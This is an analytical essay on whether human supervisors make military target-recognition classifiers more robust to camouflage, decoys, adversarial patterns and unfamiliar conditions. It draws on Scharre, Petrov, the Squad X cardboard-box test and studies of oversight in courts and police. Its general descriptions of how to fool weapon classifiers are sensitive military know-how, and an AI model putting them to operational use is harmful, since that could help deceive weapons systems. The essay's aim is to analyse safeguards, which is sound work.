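# Do human supervisors make weapon classifiers more robust to deception and unfamiliar conditions?

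## Classifiers, deception and the human supervisor

Automatic target recognition uses software to find and identify military targets in data from cameras, radars and other sensors. It relies on a classifier, a program that assigns an object in the data to a category such as tank, truck or decoy. Armed forces want classifiers because they have too few people to watch every camera and because searching video by eye for hours is, according to *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024), tedious and exhausting. Where a classifier can lead to an attack, there is often a supervisor, a person who can approve, correct or stop its identification before anyone uses force.

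People disagree about whether a human supervisor makes a weapon more robust, or harder to fool. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June order on AI in national security, distinguishes robustness from reliability. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, while a robust one keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended use. A classifier can be very reliable but hardly robust because of how engineers train it.

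### How a classifier arrives at a label

Training starts with images that people have labelled. For each image, the classifier runs the pixel values through many arithmetic steps with adjustable settings to compute a score for each category. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of them all. The training software then adjusts the settings to slightly raise the probability of the correct category. After many thousands of adjustments, the classifier gives high probabilities to the right labels on the training images and, if those images were varied enough, on new images like them. In use, it returns the category with the highest probability, and that probability is the confidence score.

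Suppose a classifier with three categories computes scores of 6 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for decoy. The softmax gives tank 99.1 per cent, truck 0.7 and decoy 0.2. Now suppose an image unlike anything in the training set produces scores of −4, −9 and −10, low for every category. The softmax again gives tank 99.1 per cent, because it depends only on the gaps between the scores.

A classifier's confidence score only compares the available categories with one another. The percentages must add up to 100 even when the camera is pointing at something outside those categories, such as a combine harvester, and they don't measure how far the image is from the training data. An image's distance from the training data can even raise confidence. If long barrels raise the tank score, a crane with a boom longer than any gun may score higher than a real tank. Engineers can add a separate test of familiarity,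 which the confidence score can't replace, and have the classifier decline to answer (abstain) when an image fails it.

Van Lier and colleagues trained a detector, a classifier that also finds the object in the picture, on a narrow set of films. It drew a box around each vehicle and returned an objectness score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the box holds an object at all, along with a probability for the class. The films came from a public database and showed nine vehicles: seven Soviet military types, including the T-72 tank, plus a pickup truck and an SUV. Each vehicle drove round a circle 100 metres across, at about 16 kilometres an hour, for about a minute at each of several distances from the camera. The team altered brightness, noise and zoom to add variety. A detector trained only on these films has had no example of a T-72 dug into a hillside with only its turret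 showing. The objectness score comes from the same training, so it gives no independent warning that a scene is unfamiliar.

Test scores can hide this because a benchmark is a fixed set of labelled test images, and its headline figure is usually an average over all of them. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 test images resemble the training data and the other 100 show decoys, odd weather or new equipment. A classifier that gets 98 per cent of the familiar images and 30 per cent of the rare ones right scores 97.3 per cent overall. If it got every rare image wrong, it would still score 97.0 per cent. An enemy who learns of the weakness will make the rare cases more common, and once they make up half the objects on the battlefield, the same classifier is right 64 per cent of the time.

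The problem is worse when the test images come from the same recordings as the training images. Van Lier and colleagues trained on every fifteenth frame and evaluated on all of them, so where training and test covered the same films, each test frame lay within a second or so of a training frame. That was reasonable for their purpose of attacking a working detector, but such a baseline still measures only reliability.

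### Four ways to defeat a classifier

Camouflage makes an object blend into its surroundings, so the sensor data contain less information that the classifier can use. For example, a crew drapes netting and cut branches over a self-propelled gun at the edge of a wood, and the classifier does not detect it.

A decoy is an object made to be mistaken for a real target. An inflatable missile launcher with a heater in place of an engine gets the label "launcher" and draws a missile that costs far more than the decoy.

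An adversarial pattern is a surface pattern that an attacker computes, using knowledge of how classifiers work, to make a classifier miss or mislabel an object. For example, a crew might fix printed panels to the roof of a tank so that a drone's classifier labels the tank a truck.

Unfamiliar conditions are terrain, weather, equipment or behaviour that differ from those in the training data. Researchers call such inputs "out of distribution". For example, a classifier trained only on images of bare tanks in summer might be given images of tanks in snow with steel cages over their turrets.

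Camouflage mostly causes misses and decoys mostly cause false alarms, while adversarial patterns and unfamiliar conditions can cause either. Whom each is meant to fool matters more here than the type of error. Armies developed camouflage and decoys to fool human eyes long before classifiers existed, so there is no obvious reason to expect a person to see through them. Adversarial patterns are designed to fool software. Unfamiliar conditions can arise without anyone intending them, although an enemy can seek them out.

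Some adversarial attacks are easier for a person to see than others. Van Lier and colleagues note that patches on objects mislead the software but are often plain to the naked eye, whereas a pattern covering the whole image can be nearly invisible and still cause confident wrong answers. An attacker has to introduce a whole-image pattern through the camera or its output stream, and the version they studied also assumed full knowledge of the detector, which they call a worst case. They add that an attacker who expects a human operator has to keep the attack invisible to that operator. If they are right, a supervisor limits what the enemy can do but also gives the enemy a reason to design deceptions that fool both the person and the software.

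### What the supervisor sees and may do

A supervisor in the loop must approve each engagement, while a system with a supervisor on the loop proceeds unless the person stops it. If the supervisor does nothing, whether from doubt or because they are busy with another screen, the attack goes ahead only when the supervisor is on the loop.

*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), an essay on the American law and security site Just Security, roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, which may engage only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. "On the loop" comes closest to operator-supervised autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon in the full sense selects and engages targets without further human intervention once it is activated.

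A weapon's place in this scheme depends as much on orders as on engineering. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, who can step in during a mission that the drone could finish by itself. But Just Security reports that in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on every potential target, which puts the person in the loop.

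A person may also approve an attack well before the classifier makes its last decision. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks, which scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. A person approved the attack on the formation, but the software would now have to pick out single vehicles, and nobody would be watching to notice if one were a decoy or a tractor. Something similar happened in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but each drone carried software that could identify and prioritise targets and keep it flying after it lost its radio link.

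A supervisor's ability to catch errors also depends on what the screen shows. A supervisor who sees the raw video or radar picture can form a second opinion from the same evidence, and may notice that a "tank" has left no tracks in the mud. A supervisor who sees only the machine's label, say a tank symbol on a map with 0.97 beside it, can check it only against outside knowledge, such as whether intelligence reports place tanks in that valley. The 0.97 does not help, for the reasons above. A display can also draw the label on top of the video, but this raises the separate concern of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it.

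A supervisor who sees only what the classifier has flagged cannot find what it missed, and so adds no protection against successful camouflage. Showing the supervisor the raw feed does not help if an attacker has altered it in a way the eye cannot detect.

### What US policy requires

The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, but it does not require constant human control. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update within 90 days, and in late July Just Security described it as still pending.

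The key phrase has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that they had left it vague on purpose because the right amount of judgment changes with the setting. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, says the directive aims to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The directive addresses novelty and deception by requiring senior officials, rather than operators, to review a weapon again when its environment, its targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures differ substantially from those they approved.

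In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, but did not publish, a targeting doctrine that anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, however, that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would write the human-judgment phrase into law, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. At the United Nations, the United States and Russia forced negotiators to drop a human-review requirement for AI-selected targets from a proposed framework on lethal autonomous weapons, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays Washington Post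 reporting.

### The claim under debate

None of these texts settles whether the human judgment they call for improves identification. Two rates decide that. The catch rate is the share of the classifier's errors that the supervisor corrects, and the false override rate is the share of its correct answers that the supervisor wrongly overturns. If the classifier errs in a share e of cases, then classifier and supervisor together err in:

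e × (1 − catch rate) + (1 − e) × false override rate

In an invented example, a supervisor catches 60 per cent of a classifier's errors and wrongly overrides 2 per cent of its correct classifications. On familiar ground, where the classifier errs in 2 per cent of cases, the supervisor raises the error rate slightly, to about 2.8 per cent. In unfamiliar snow, where the classifier errs in 40 per cent of cases, the supervisor cuts the error rate to 17.2 per cent. The second calculation assumes that the supervisor does as well in the snow as elsewhere, and much of the disagreement is over that assumption.

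The catch rate depends in turn on error overlap, which is how often the person and the classifier are wrong on the same cases. Suppose each of them, working alone, mislabels 10 images in 100. If they mislabel the same ten, the supervisor can't catch any of the classifier's errors. If they share only one error, the supervisor can catch the other nine. But a supervisor who always substitutes their own label also overturns nine correct ones, which leaves ten errors, as before. To benefit from low overlap, the supervisor has to know when to distrust the classifier and override it only then. Alternatively, the supervisor can hold fire whenever the two disagree. Only the shared error then gets through, but eighteen engagements are halted, including nine in which the classifier was right.

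More precisely, the claim is that when an enemy deceives a weapon's classifier, or the weapon meets conditions unlike its training data, a supervisor who can approve, correct or stop its identifications reduces the total number of wrong identifications, counting those the supervisor introduces. This claim divides into five questions.

- Do the same things fool people and classifiers? If a good decoy takes in both, error overlap is high and the catch rate is low however careful the supervisor is.
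- Do people cope better than classifiers with novelty, such as terrain, weather or equipment that neither has met before?
- Can supervisors tell which cases are unusual, so that they step in on those and leave the rest alone?
- Do they still check the evidence once the machine has given its answer?
- Could machines do the job alone, for instance by combining several sensors or by abstaining, without a person at the moment of firing?

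## The case that people supply robustness classifiers lack

People who think a supervisor makes a weapon harder to fool usually start with how software fails. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is a US Army veteran and former Pentagon policy analyst who has worked out the argument in detail. In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, Scharre (2015) called machine intelligence brittle because it can outperform people within the bounds of its design but fail badly outside them. He wrote that human intelligence copes better with ambiguity and changed surroundings.

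### The supervisor as a fail-safe

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, grants that a weapon's software does its basic job under most conditions and asks what happens when it fails. He distinguishes three roles that people play in an attack. As essential operators, they supply the skill the weapon needs to hit its target. As moral agents, they judge whether destroying a target justifies the likely harm to others. As fail-safes, they can halt the weapon if it malfunctions or the situation changes. He expects software to take over the operator's role in many weapons, often doing it better, but thinks the other two roles may be far harder to automate.

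His example is an air attack in Serbia. On 17 April 1999 two American F-15E crews went after a mobile radar. One of them launched an AGM-130 at coordinates from the air operations centre. A crew member steers this weapon remotely through an infrared camera in its nose. Twelve seconds from impact the picture cleared and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered into an empty field. The tape later showed the outline of an Orthodox church and nothing anyone could identify as a radar. The officer corrected a mistake under time pressure, but the mistaken target came from the operations centre rather than from a classifier. He was also steering by the video, so he was already looking at the right thing, which may not be true of a supervisor who only presses a button to approve.

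The rest of Scharre's argument is about time. He defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do from when it starts to fail until a person can correct it. That harm depends on the warhead, the rate of fire, the ammunition on board and how far the weapon can travel. He compares several anti-radar weapons, assuming they all carry the same faulty software, which mistakes friendly radars for enemy ones.

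- The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that an operator chose. A mistake costs one missile, and the operator can hold back the next.
- The Harpy, a loitering munition, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. It still hits only one target, but it has far more chances to find a wrong one, and the operator may be unable to recall those already in the air.
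- A drone with several missiles and no supervisor could go on attacking friendly radars until it ran out of ammunition.
- The same drone with a person approving each target would stop as soon as that person saw what was happening.

A supervisor can be useful without spotting the first error. If the drone carries six missiles and its software mislabels every radar it meets, it makes six wrong attacks without supervision. A supervisor who approves the first attack and then realises what it hit cuts the total to one. But the supervisor has to find out quickly, and one who is hundreds of kilometres from the target may not learn what the first missile struck until the other five have been launched.

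Scharre's evidence is the Patriot, an American air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft, a Tornado and an F-18, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. People were in the loop both times. He accepts that their errors contributed, but argues that crews quickly regained control and kept the accidents from becoming mass fratricide. His own account gives some reason to doubt this. Whatever crews learned from the loss of the Tornado did not prevent a Patriot radar from locking on to an American F-16 a day later, and the F-16's pilot destroyed the radar. Scharre also warns that crews who trust automation without good reason are in the loop "in name only".

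He prefers the arrangement in C-RAM, which defends American bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Its software tracks incoming rounds and marks a no-fire sector around every friendly aircraft, more precisely than a person could. An operator then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that the sky is clear before authorising the shot. The operator is there to catch problems the software's designers did not foresee. An article in Defense One (2015) argues for having both because testers can harden a system only against risks they know about. It calls for "human circuit breakers", named after the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge, and for "human firewalls" against hacking and spoofing (feeding a system false data).

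That reasoning matters more as armies use classifiers in more places. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper that urges the US Congress to require human involvement by law, points out that weapons able to fire without supervision are old. But it argues that armed forces now use modern AI in a much wider range of situations than the earlier, more tightly bounded systems faced.

### Judgment about intent

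Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, bases his argument for human judgment on a decision he got wrong. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an October essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes a firefight in the Khowst mountains in August 2009. Twenty hours in, his men had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet and taken several casualties. Intercepted radio traffic indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers, watching through high-power scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. With every input in agreement, Ramos authorised them to fire. The position was the wrong one, and two Rangers were wounded, one of them by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

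Ramos writes that AI systems combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. He still wants a person to make the decision, with the machine informing that person.

His reason is that close combat depends on judging intent. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Someone at an upstairs window may be hanging out laundry or about to shoot. Soldiers judge intent from behaviour, setting and social cues, whereas software compares pixels with statistical patterns. Ramos doubts that more data or computing power will enable software to do the same, and he names Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, among those who think it will. He limits his claim to ground combat and accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is little clutter.

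His reply answers only part of the objection. The platoon's mistake in 2009 was about who was where, not about intent, since nobody doubted that the enemy meant to attack. Software with good position data might determine that more accurately than exhausted men in drifting smoke. By his own account, the machine would have caught the human error. That is a good argument for using both, but it does little to show that the person is the fail-safe. His street examples are more persuasive, though they mostly concern whether someone correctly identified as a person is a threat. Software that sorts vehicles into tanks, trucks and decoys has a narrower job, in which intent matters mainly when the enemy has staged what the camera sees.

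In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Anna Hehir (2026) argues more broadly that algorithms "perceive patterns, not context", and so fail to understand people's fast-changing behaviour in war. She says autonomous weapons cannot tell a combatant from a child or recognise surrender.

Part of this is literally true for a classifier whose only input is an image. If a truck carrying a long pipe produces identical images beside a waterworks and behind the front line, the classifier has to give both the same scores. A supervisor who read in that morning's report that engineers were repairing the water main can treat the two cases differently. But this limit comes as much from what the software receives as from what it can do with it, and a system that also took in reports and maps could use some of the same context. Hehir cites no experiment on the point. She also concedes much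 of the case against supervisors, writing that people trust software too much and that operators in Gaza spent seconds approving strikes. She wants rules that would make human control more than a formality.

### Failing on different cases

This case assumes that people and machines "have different kinds of accidents", as Scharre (2018) puts it in a set of briefing slides. If so, their errors overlap little, and a supervisor can catch some of the classifier's mistakes. The nearly invisible whole-image patterns that van Lier and colleagues studied are one likely example of such a difference, though this needs testing on people.

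Scharre draws a comparison with chess. In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer. A year later he started a form of chess in which a person and a program play as a team, often called a centaur. The program prevents blunders, while the person sets the strategy, directs the search towards promising moves and chooses between programs that disagree. Scharre wrote in 2016 that such teams played better than people or programs alone, and he wanted the same division of labour in decisions to attack.

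A footnote in the same report weakens the comparison. When players have only 30 to 60 seconds per move, he notes, the person adds nothing and may introduce errors. He expected this to spread to slower games as programs improved, until people added nothing however long they had. Making different mistakes from the machine is therefore not enough if the person has no time to think or is much weaker than the machine. War favours the person more than chess does, because chess has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board. *Minotaurs Not Centaurs (2023)* predicts teams in which AI directs the people, and someone taking orders from software is badly placed to correct it.

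### Acting on something new

According to a review from NDU Press (2023), Kenneth Payne, whose book *I, Warbot* is about AI in war, argues that a program cannot understand a novel situation unless someone has programmed it for that situation or given it data to learn from. A person often can, because general knowledge covers cases that training left out. For example, any sentry knows that cardboard boxes don't walk, even though no army trains sentries to watch for ones that do.

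The example comes from a test in Squad X, a programme run by the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) that aimed to make AI a partner to infantry squads. DARPA (2019) describes the programme's field trials with US Marines in California. Scharre describes the test in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), drawing on Phil Root, an army officer who managed the programme. Part of the work was a system to detect people approaching a squad in a city. Root told Scharre that people are harder to detect than tanks, because a tank looks like a tank even when it moves, while a person looks different walking, standing or carrying a weapon.

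According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to supply training data. On the seventh day, the team made the exercise a game. Business Insider adds that the robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle, and any Marine who could touch it undetected would win. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres. Another two crept up under a cardboard box, giggling so loudly that Root could hear them. One stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked. The system detected none of the eight Marines who took part.

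Scharre calls the cause distributional shift, because the system was trained on examples of people walking and the Marines stopped walking. A detector trained on tanks driving in circles would have the same problem with a tank dug into a hillside.

The test had no human supervisor, so it cannot show how much one would have helped. A comparison would need people who watched the same video without knowing about the game. Root heard the giggling, but he was there and knew what the Marines were doing, while a guard at the end of a long night would not have known. The system failed by not raising an alert, so a supervisor could have noticed the box only by watching the raw video.

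The Marines showed their ingenuity as attackers, inventing several working disguises in a day. This is a good reason to expect trouble for classifiers in war, but weaker evidence that other people would see through the disguises. Still, it is hard to believe the box would fool them. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do by 2023. His lasting point is that such edge cases will always exist, because an enemy keeps changing its behaviour. Engineers could add boxes and somersaults to the training data, and the next squad would try something else. Experiments are needed to compare people and classifiers in terrain and weather new to both.

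### Asking what the enemy would do

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental ballistic missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report the attack to higher headquarters. He reported a malfunction instead. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre's 2016 report gives two reasons for Petrov's decision. A first strike with only five missiles made no sense to him, and the computer system was new, so he thought an error more likely. The headline of a 1999 Washington Post interview that Scharre cites suggests a less analytical decision: "I Had a Funny Feeling in My Gut".

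A mistake at that moment would have been dangerous because tension between the two countries was high, and some Soviet leaders feared that Able Archer 83, a large NATO exercise due soon afterwards, was cover for a surprise attack.

Without a better view of the American missile fields than the satellites had, Petrov could still ask how the United States would start a nuclear war, and the alarm did not fit the answer. A calculation with invented figures shows why this works. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any given night is 1 in 10,000, and the system always reports a real attack but also raises a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. False alarms then outnumber real ones by about ten to one, so an alarm means an attack only about 9 per cent of the time. This alarm showed only five missiles. If 1 real attack in 100 would begin with as few as that, compared with half of all false alarms,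 the chance that this alarm is real falls to about 0.2 per cent.

The same question helps against battlefield deception. Even if a classifier gives a row of parked tanks a score of 0.97, the supervisor can ask why an enemy who has hidden every other tank would leave these in the open. Scharre thinks people resist some kinds of hacking for the same reason. Soldiers who hear a radio order to attack their own side may well take it for a clumsy enemy trick, and they can dismiss target coordinates that match their own base.

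But an enemy can exploit this kind of reasoning too. If American planners had known that Soviet officers would dismiss a small salvo, a small salvo would have been a good way to begin an attack. Petrov's success also depended on his distrusting a new system and being willing to depart from procedure, and armies don't usually train people to do either. A programmer could have written his rule into the software, so that an alarm for fewer than, say, twenty missiles triggered a check, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand, whereas Petrov worked it out on the night.

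Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that people who want a human in the loop for nuclear weapons presumably have someone like Petrov in mind. Petrov is famous because he was right, and nobody can estimate a catch rate from one success chosen in hindsight. The false override rate is even harder to estimate, because no country has ever launched a nuclear missile at another. Every warning of such an attack has therefore been false, and an officer who dismissed them all without looking would have a perfect record. Scharre mentions an alarming number of other nuclear near-misses, but these include only cases that ended without disaster. Scharre also admits that nobody knows what headquarters would have done if Petrov had reported an attack.

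### One weakness in every copy

Even if supervisors were no more accurate than classifiers on average, they might still prevent the worst outcomes. Scharre argues that a flaw in one weapon's software is probably present in every weapon with the same software, so a fleet can fail all at once. People are "idiosyncratic", so although one person can make a terrible mistake, thousands of people are extremely unlikely to make precisely the same one.

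Suppose each of an army's 1,000 drones meets one decoy, and any given decoy design has a 5 per cent chance of fooling the classifier. If the drones' errors were independent, about 50 would attack decoys, and the number would almost always fall between 30 and 70. Now suppose that all the drones carry the same classifier, the enemy uses a single decoy design, and the classifier responds to it the same way every time. There is then a 95 per cent chance that no drone attacks a decoy and a 5 per cent chance that all 1,000 do. The average is still 50, but the army now risks losing every drone to decoys. If a different person supervised each drone, and each person independently had a 60 per cent chance of rejecting the decoy, the army would lose about 400 drones instead of 1,000 when the decoy fooled the classifier.

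Such a failure would be worse if the classifier mistook friendly vehicles for enemy ones. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* says the risk of fratricide happening too quickly for people to intervene gives armed forces their own reason to keep people in the chain as a fail-safe.

An enemy who captures one drone can also search for the shared weakness by testing paint schemes and decoys against its classifier until one works, and then use that one against every drone of the same type, whereas nobody can do this with a thousand supervisors. But engineers who learn of the trick can send one correction to the whole fleet, while people have to be told and retrained. Real copies are also less uniform than the example suggests, since each drone sees the decoy from a different angle and in different light.

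The argument is weakest in assuming that people make independent errors. Ramos's snipers and machine gunners were different men with different equipment, yet they all agreed on the wrong position. Supervisors go through the same training, learn from the same recognition charts and may see the same label on their screens. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which relying on shared models reduces the differences in thinking that let people notice what those models miss. If they are right, supervisors who rely on the classifier will tend to fail when it does. The protection also shrinks as each person supervises more drones. With one supervisor for every 250, four people decide what happens to all 1,000, and a single wrong approval of a whole group would send 250 drones at decoys.

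## The case that supervisors add little, and the view that it depends on conditions

Sceptics agree with Scharre that classifiers fail badly outside their training. They doubt that a person watching the classifier will notice.

### When the supervisor is fooled too

People who build decoy tanks probably design them to fool human observers as well as software. A supervisor can reject a decoy only if something looks wrong, which is less likely with a better decoy.

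People also misidentify targets that nobody has disguised. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, describes a 1994 case in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). American F-15 pilots patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. A controller on the radar plane supporting the F-15s had cleared the Black Hawks to enter the zone, but the controller talking to the F-15s did not know. One government investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident.

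Michael Santoro, a professor of management, disputes Scharre's argument from novelty in *Designing Lethal Decisions*, a Modern War Institute essay. He asks why one operator under extreme time pressure would do better in a situation too new for a model trained on extensive operational data. He imagines soldiers who know only that a threat may involve a white van, and who judge each van by how it moves, the time of day and what is nearby. Santoro argues that if those cues are regular enough to guide a person, engineers can put them into a model. If they aren't, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress, which he thinks is no basis for a decision to kill.

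This leaves out cues that are regular but that nobody anticipated, such as a cardboard box that walks. Santoro's reply is more convincing for a grey shape on a thermal image, where knowing how the world works helps the supervisor less.

Even a supervisor who can recognise errors has to know which identifications to check. ARI, which favours human involvement, concedes that neither operators nor current systems can be relied on to spot a classifier's confident errors in unfamiliar conditions as they happen. Suppose 5 of a day's 500 identifications are wrong and the supervisor has time to examine 50 closely. A supervisor who picks those 50 at random will examine, on average, one of the errors every two days.

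Approval can also become routine. Keating cites reports by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that early in the Gaza war soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system for identifying Hamas targets, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time. He also discussed a false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship's cargo with Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution. She said there were always bad intelligence officers who left out how uncertain their data were and never asked where the data came from, but that AI makes it much easier to be confident and harder to see the source.

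Schneider describes, from experience rather than measurement, how a doubt can be lost before it reaches the supervisor. If an analyst passes on "nuclear components" without the "possibly", the officer who approves the boarding has no reason to hesitate. But people dropped such qualifiers before the software existed, so removing the software would not stop them.

Keating gives a weaker reason, pointing out that automation lowers the total number of errors but raises the share due to people. That share would rise even if people got no worse. If machine errors fell from 80 to 20 while human errors stayed at 20, it would rise from 20 to 50 per cent.

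### Evidence from courts and police

The most detailed sceptical argument concerns civilian government. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, court rulings and guidance documents that call for people to oversee software. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, fourteen stress an official's freedom to disagree with it, and seven demand "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes that none of these approaches reliably protects people from the software's mistakes.

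An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click a button to approve them. Letting people overrule the software helps only if they do so in the right cases, and most of the studies Green cites found that they don't. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, which has increased detention rates. Many policies that require "meaningful" human oversight ask for explanations of how the software works, but these can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

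Green traces these results to a mismatch that Bainbridge described in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". An organisation adopts software because it outperforms the staff, then asks the same staff to find its mistakes. Suppose there are two possible labels, the software is right 90 per cent of the time, the supervisor is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 26 cases in 100, and a supervisor who always overrode the software in those cases would correct 8 errors and introduce 18.

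But if bad weather cuts the software's accuracy to 60 per cent and leaves the supervisor's at 80, they disagree on 44 cases in 100 and the supervisor is right in 32 of them. Green's evidence comes mostly from ordinary caseloads, so we can learn little from it about the rare conditions in which a supervisor is supposed to be useful. Many of the studies also concern predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A supervisor with a video feed can check the software's answer by looking at the truck, which a judge cannot do with a prediction. The facial recognition example is closer to target identification, and people did badly at it. Green also mentions that staff using a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

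### How a weak safeguard can do harm

Green argues that requiring a supervisor who adds nothing can do an army much more harm than wasting a salary and some time, because the requirement makes people feel safe adopting software that they would otherwise reject.

In the earlier example of a classifier in snow, a supervisor who caught 60 per cent of the errors cut the error rate from 40 to 17.2 per cent. A commander who would accept an error rate of at most 20 per cent would not use the classifier alone in snow, but would use it with that supervisor. If the supervisor is overloaded and catches only 10 per cent of the errors, the error rate is 37.2 per cent, and the commander has taken a risk that he would have refused without the supervisor.

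Courts have reasoned much as this commander does. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score is useless if it can't change any sentence, and that if it can, it needs a better safeguard than the judge's freedom to ignore it.

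A supervisor also gives an organisation someone to blame. Police in Detroit arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had himself said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues that, in targeting, a reviewer who can't check the software's reasoning slows the attack without making it safer, but can still be blamed afterwards.

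In the snow example, the commander would not have deployed the classifier if he had measured the real catch rate. To prevent such mistakes, Green proposes that an agency presume oversight does not work until it has shown otherwise, by testing people with the software in the laboratory before adopting it and then monitoring them in use. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the decision. An army could hardly publish its catch rates, but it could run the same trials and show the results to a legislature in secret.

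### One premise, two conclusions

Sceptics argue that a person at the moment of firing won't reliably correct the machine. Some conclude that machines should act alone within limits that people have tested and set in advance, while others conclude that armies should not use such weapons at all.

Santoro is closer to those who would let the machine decide. Any identification system has to trade missed threats against false alarms, and he wants commanders to set that balance in advance, in line with doctrine, law and the rules of engagement, rather than leave it to whoever is on shift. People in the field would instead watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as a drift in what it attacks, and step in then. This role is close to Scharre's fail-safe, a person who limits the damage after the first error. Santoro and Scharre disagree about whether a person should approve each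 target, but agree that someone should be able to stop the weapon.

The Cipher Brief essay argues that an army should either make human review genuine, by slowing the system down or narrowing its job, or admit that the machine is making the decision and design the controls and lines of responsibility accordingly. It rejects both full autonomy and full human control as general policies, on the grounds that the first risks catastrophic errors and the second loses to a faster enemy.

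Hehir, who represents the other conclusion, wants real human control but also sets out the case that the International Committee of the Red Cross and many campaign groups make for prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people. She does not expect better software to remove the danger. A system that could reliably tell friend from foe could also pick out particular people or groups to kill, and a cheap, capable weapon could spread to regimes and terrorists.

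Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether tests before a war can show how a machine will behave during one. If they can, an army can do without a supervisor who adds nothing in the tests. If they can't, removing the supervisor leaves an unreliable machine on its own. But part of Hehir's case would hold even if the tests were perfect, because it concerns what people would do with a weapon that works.

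Green accepts neither conclusion as a general rule. He would ban some uses outright, however accurate the software, and sort the rest by how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is. His scheme is for civilian agencies, but it carries over fairly easily to weapons. Recognising an incoming mortar round takes little discretion, so the machine should mostly do it if the software has proved itself. Recognising a tank in unfamiliar snow also takes little discretion, but the software is not trustworthy there, so people should decide, and use the software only if trials show that it improves their decisions. Judging whether someone at a window is a threat takes a great deal of discretion, so people should do it alone if the software is untrustworthy. In war, however, an enemy can suddenly make trustworthy software untrustworthy without the army noticing.

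### Certifying the weapon before use

Cummings would move the human contribution to an earlier stage. She thinks "meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners prefer, has no agreed meaning and may be a distraction. A pilot dodging missiles or a drone operator swamped with data is unlikely to catch a mistake. She proposes "meaningful human certification", which has two layers. A senior person certifies whether and under what conditions a target is legitimate. Separately, the weapon has to pass strict tests showing that it identifies targets, responds to surprises and obeys the rules of engagement better than people do in similar circumstances.

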